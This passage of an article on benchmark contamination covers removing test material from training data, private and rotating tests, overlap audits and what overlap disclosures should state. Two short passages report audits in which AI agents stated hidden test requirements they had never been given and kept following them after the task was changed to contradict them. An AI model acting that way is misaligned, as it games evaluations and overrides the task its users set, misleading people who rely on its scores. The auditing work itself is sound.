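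Altered test sets such as DROP-CS and BoolQ-CS are especially likely to cause such errors, because their makers often changed a question or passage just enough to change the answer, and a model that has memorised the original may give the old answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites audits that found similar behaviour in a recent AI agent. In 23 per cent of its attempts, the agent stated hidden test requirements it had never been given, and it kept following them after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

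Gains and losses of this kind can cancel out. If overlap leads a model to answer 20 more questions correctly and 20 others incorrectly, 40 answers change but the score stays the same. Hartill and colleagues' similarity measure can't reliably find the harmful cases because it compares answers as well as inputs, so it rates pairs with different answers as less similar. To find these cases, an auditor has to match pairs by input alone, then estimate the effect separately for pairs with the same answer and pairs with different answers.

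## Preventing overlap and reporting what remains

Keeping test material out of the training data from the start usually takes less work than estimating the effect of overlap later, which often requires a comparison model or a second round of training. Developers can remove test material from the training mixture, keep the test or its answers secret, or write new tests. Each method misses some overlap, and secrecy is hardly possible for a collection built from datasets that are already public. Anyone publishing results therefore has to report the overlap that remains.

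### Removing test material from the training data

*The Flan Collection* used MMLU's 57 exams as a held-out test, so before training it removed the tasks made from MMLU in Super-NaturalInstructions, one of the collections it merged.

The training mixture still included ARC's science questions and a set of middle-school science exams. The MMLU score therefore shows how well the model handles new exams, but not whether it can take a science exam without practice. The mixture also included the 76 reworded test questions that Yang and colleagues found in FLAN. Even if the model got all 76 right only because it had trained on them, this would add about half a point to its score. Its lead over the best model of the same size trained on another collection was 4.2 points without examples in the prompt and 17.6 with them, so these questions can't explain the lead. *The Flan Collection* describes no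 search for other shared questions or sources.

Developers can also search the training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes removing every training document that matched a test question from any of the 18 benchmarks in its results. A match had to include a run of at least eight tokens from the question, so paraphrases and translations could stay in. For ARC and GSM-8K, only matches with the test questions counted, so their training questions may still be in the data. This filtering is reasonable for testing models on new examples, but it doesn't justify calling ARC an unseen task for these models.

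Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can filter any document containing it from their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the string is often missing from copies of a test and from the sources of its material.

### Keeping answers or whole tests secret

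*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) contains eleven classification tasks that people need done in practice, such as finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Participants upload predictions for the unlabelled test texts, and the organisers score them only once a week, which limits how much participants can learn about the labels from repeated attempts.

For nine of the eleven datasets, however, the test labels are also available elsewhere. The other two, whose labels are private, have 599 of the 28,712 test examples (about 2 per cent). Alex and colleagues discourage participants from looking for the labels, but that can't keep the labels out of a language model's pretraining data. GPT-3's F1 score was on average 0.16 below that of human crowdworkers on the two private tasks, and 0.10 below on the other nine. Exposure to the labels in pretraining could produce this pattern, but so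 could a difference in difficulty, and two tasks are too few to tell.

RAFT lets participants train on the test texts and search the web, because someone with a real classification task could do both. Test text gave no special advantage in Dubey's experiment, but a web search could lead to the published labels. Alex and colleagues left out one fact-checking dataset because all its answers could be found by searching a single website.

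These rules also affect what counts as a leak. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found a passage from RAFT in The Pile, a public training corpus. RAFT's rules allow training on that passage as long as its label isn't included.

With a fully private test, developers don't get the questions either. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks unrelated to the ARC science questions, has moved in this direction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three sets of tasks:

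- a public set that demonstrates the format
- a semi-private set for testing models through their developers' online interfaces, which carries a small risk of leakage
- a fully private set for the official competition

The previous version had about ten public tasks for every private one. Most of the tasks are now private, and by design the public set does not cover everything the private sets test.

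A private test loses much of its value if the public tasks are too similar to it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that this has happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI. In one test, a model used ARC-AGI's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model had probably trained on public puzzles, and that training could help it with private puzzles of the same kind.

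Reporting public and private scores together provides a rough check for overfitting to the public tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.1 per cent on the public tasks and 72.9 on the semi-private ones. The developers disclose that they tuned their system on the public set, and they take the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. But there are only 120 public tasks, so the public score alone has a 95 per cent margin of error of almost eight points, and the gap is weak evidence for or against overfitting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that only 13 of 66 papers gave both scores.

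A test hidden from a model during evaluation can also still be in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the audit in which an AI agent stated hidden test requirements. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one. In another check, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests require for a piece of four-part harmony. A better model might also guess such rules more often, so the counts alone don't prove exposure.

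### Replacing the questions

A test written after a model's training data ends can't have been in that data. LiveBench, a collection of 21 datasets in seven categories, uses recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), LiveBench's makers replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so the whole benchmark is replaced roughly every six months.

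Replacing questions can be expensive if experts have to check them. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned medical case reports from the first half of 2025 into 6,605 questions about 1,407 cases, and they plan to update the benchmark twice a year. A language model wrote the questions, and 239 physicians checked them. The physicians' work took 1,772 hours and cost $42,304, or about $30 per case in the final benchmark. Two updates of similar size would cost about $85,000 a year at that rate, excluding computing.

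The best of the 26 models tested had a case accuracy of 35.7 per cent. In a pilot study, GPT-5 reached 45.0 per cent on older cases but scored nearly ten points lower on cases published after its training data ended. Wang, Guo and colleagues attribute such drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The newer cases may also have been harder. Comparing models with different cut-off dates on the same cases would help separate these explanations.

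The questions in a new test soon predate the cut-off dates of newer models. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) divides competition problems into those from before and after each model's cut-off date. Only 20 per cent of the problems were new for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models compared did better on older problems overall, but the pattern varied between competitions, so differences in difficulty probably played a part. Dating each question still takes little effort and lets researchers report results on old and new questions separately as new models come out.

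### Keeping a version fixed

CrossFit's checksums and FLEX's shared test episodes also let an auditor later identify exactly which examples developers used to test a model. Neither prevents overlap, and a test that stays the same for years has more time to spread across the web.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test for benchmark leakage in four base models. The researchers gave the models ordinary few-shot prompts and let them continue writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85.4 per cent of the test questions in OpenBookQA, one of UnifiedQA's datasets, with the options and correct answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out none. Under the Anti-Hack score, which counts leaked examples as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. A checksum would not have detected the leakage, because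 it only confirms that the models were given the same test.

### The conflict with openness

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private on the grounds that exposure can't be reversed, and releases only a few examples that aren't part of the test. The drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check it for wrong answers or for overlap with the public training tasks.

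Such checks can find serious problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that 93 professional developers had screened. OpenAI, which had helped to create it, later reported that 59.4 per cent of 138 audited tasks had flawed tests. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the benchmark. Some of the tests rejected working solutions because they required a detail that the task description didn't mention. A benchmark's creators can report such faults themselves, as OpenAI did, but when a test is private, everyone else has to trust the owner to look for faults and publish them. By contrast, anyone can easily find that SICK is on both sides of a CrossFit partition, because Ye and colleagues published their task lists.

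Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose a compromise in which benchmark makers would publish some of the numbers a language model computes while reading a question, instead of the question's text. A model could continue from those numbers to answer the question, but ordinary training requires the text. The numbers differ between models, so testers would have to translate them for each new model. People couldn't read most of the questions, so the proposal would do little to help auditors.

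Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If this year's best score is higher than last year's, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. *FutureBench* (2026) recommends testing models on both a fixed set and a new set, and reporting the two separately. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of obscure programming languages, has a more demanding plan to add at least 40 private problems every six months, retest every listed model, and publish the new results next to the old ones. This works only while the old models remain available. To protect the private problems, *EsoLang-Bench* will publish only overall results for each model, so outsiders won't be able to compare models problem by problem.

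The best arrangement for a cross-task collection is probably a fixed public test that anyone can audit, plus a small private or newly written test as a check. If a model does much worse on the smaller test, its developers should investigate before claiming that it generalises. Whoever runs the private test can publish its questions when replacing them, so that outsiders can at least check them afterwards.

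### How many developers report overlap

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at 30 language models whose developers had published results on public tests, and found that outsiders had enough information to judge the overlap for nine of them. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data beforehand. This was a low bar, since the researchers didn't judge whether the methods were any good. Three of the nine met it only after the researchers contacted the developers. The researchers also proposed a standard procedure for measuring overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives.

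In a later count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed overlap between its training data and its tests. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had all met the earlier standard. The two counts cover different models and may use different standards, so they don't show that disclosure fell from nine developers to none.

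Developers who report overlap may also look worse than those who don't. *Made in Hungary* (2026) reviews three studies of Hungarian language models. The developers of one, ChatPULI, disclosed that they had fine-tuned it on 7,344 prompts from a benchmark and that this explained part of its improvement. The other two studies don't discuss overlap. A careless reader would trust them more, although their models may have had as much exposure to benchmark data. Conferences and leaderboards could remove this disadvantage by requiring all developers to include a statement about overlap.

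### The audit of pathology slides

The most specific proposal for such a statement comes from medical imaging. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, studied models that answer questions about scanned tissue samples. Most training sets and tests in this field draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slide labels identify the hospital and the patient. The auditors could therefore calculate overlap exactly:

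patient overlap = (test patients who are also in the training data) / (all test patients)

They calculated hospital overlap in the same way. The WSI-Bench training set included 92.3 per cent of the patients in one widely used test, all of the patients in another, and 83.1 per cent of the patients in its own test set. WSI-VQA had no patients in both its training and test sets, but every hospital in its test set was also in its training set. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a model can learn to recognise those differences instead of the disease. In a text collection, a shared patient is like a shared passage, and a shared hospital is like a shared website or group of annotators.

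One published model, WSI-LLaVA, scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on patients from its training data than on others. For uterine cancer, it correctly answered 67.4 per cent of 190 questions about patients from its training data and 61.1 per cent of 36 questions about other patients. With only 36 questions in the second group, the 95 per cent margin of error for this gap is about 17 points. The auditors found gaps in the same direction in four subsets of the test, but one subset contains another, so the four gaps are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

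Zhang, Kang and colleagues propose three mandatory disclosures for any claim of zero-shot generalisation:

1. every dataset used to train the model, including those used to pretrain its image encoder
2. the patient and hospital overlap between each of those datasets and the test
3. separate scores for affected and clean test examples, if there is any overlap

The SlideChat paper, which describes an earlier model, acknowledges the overlap with one test and reports a score of 60.1 per cent on a filtered version. But it doesn't specify the filtering method or give the score on the full test, so readers can't tell what difference the filtering made.

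### What a report should state

The same disclosures suit a text collection, with a few additions. Each item below answers a question that readers of an earlier result had to investigate for themselves, or still can't answer:

| Item | What to include | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training history | Every collection and checkpoint, back to the first pretraining | FLEX's model started from UnifiedQA, which started from T5 |
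| Hold-out rule | What training and test tasks may share | ANLI counts as "unseen" under very different rules |
| Provenance table | The source of each dataset's texts, questions and labels | QNLI is a rearranged version of SQuAD |
| Matching method | The parts compared, the threshold and the number of matches | SlideChat's filter is unspecified |
| Scores | Results with and without the affected tasks, for every test | *IronLLM* gives a difference within 2.5 points for "most" benchmarks |
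| Uncertainty | The number of draws and training runs, with intervals | Many few-shot results rest on five draws or fewer |

The following statement is for an invented collection of 40 tasks. Two of its eight test tasks share source texts with training tasks. Leaving these two out lowers the average gain from upstream training from 6.5 to 5.0 points. To estimate the effect of the overlap itself, the builders also replaced the two related training tasks with unrelated ones of the same type and retrained the model. The average gain over all eight test tasks was then 5.9 points, which suggests that the shared sources had added about 0.6 points.

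| Item | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Upstream training improves few-shot accuracy on new datasets of familiar types. No claim about new task types. |
| Collection | Version 1.2: 28 training, 4 development and 8 test tasks. Task lists and file checksums are in the repository. |
| Base model | 1 billion parameters, pretrained on web text up to March 2024. No instruction tuning, according to its developers. No overlap search of the pretraining data, so earlier exposure is unknown. |
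| Hold-out rule | No dataset on both sides under any name. Shared task types and answer formats are allowed. |
| Shared sources | FilmTone (test) and FilmStars (training): the same review sentences with different labels. CityQuiz (test) and CityMatch (training): the same encyclopedia paragraphs with different questions. |
| Matching method | Separate searches of questions, passages and answers for shared runs of eight words. A language model also judged the 20 closest training examples to each test example, and a person read every flagged pair. |
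| Matches | 140 of 1,000 FilmTone sentences and 310 of 1,000 CityQuiz questions have their text in the training data. No confirmed matches for the other six test tasks. |
| Known errors | The language model missed 4 of 50 known paraphrases in a hand-checked sample. |
| Uncertainty | 20 few-shot draws per test task and one upstream training run per version. The 95 per cent intervals cover only the draws. |

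| Test tasks in the average | Accuracy without upstream training | Accuracy with upstream training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 61.0 | 67.5 | 6.5 ± 0.9 |
| Six without shared sources | 60.5 | 65.5 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| Two with shared sources | 62.5 | 73.5 | 11.0 ± 1.8 |
| All eight, after replacing the related training tasks | 61.0 | 66.9 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
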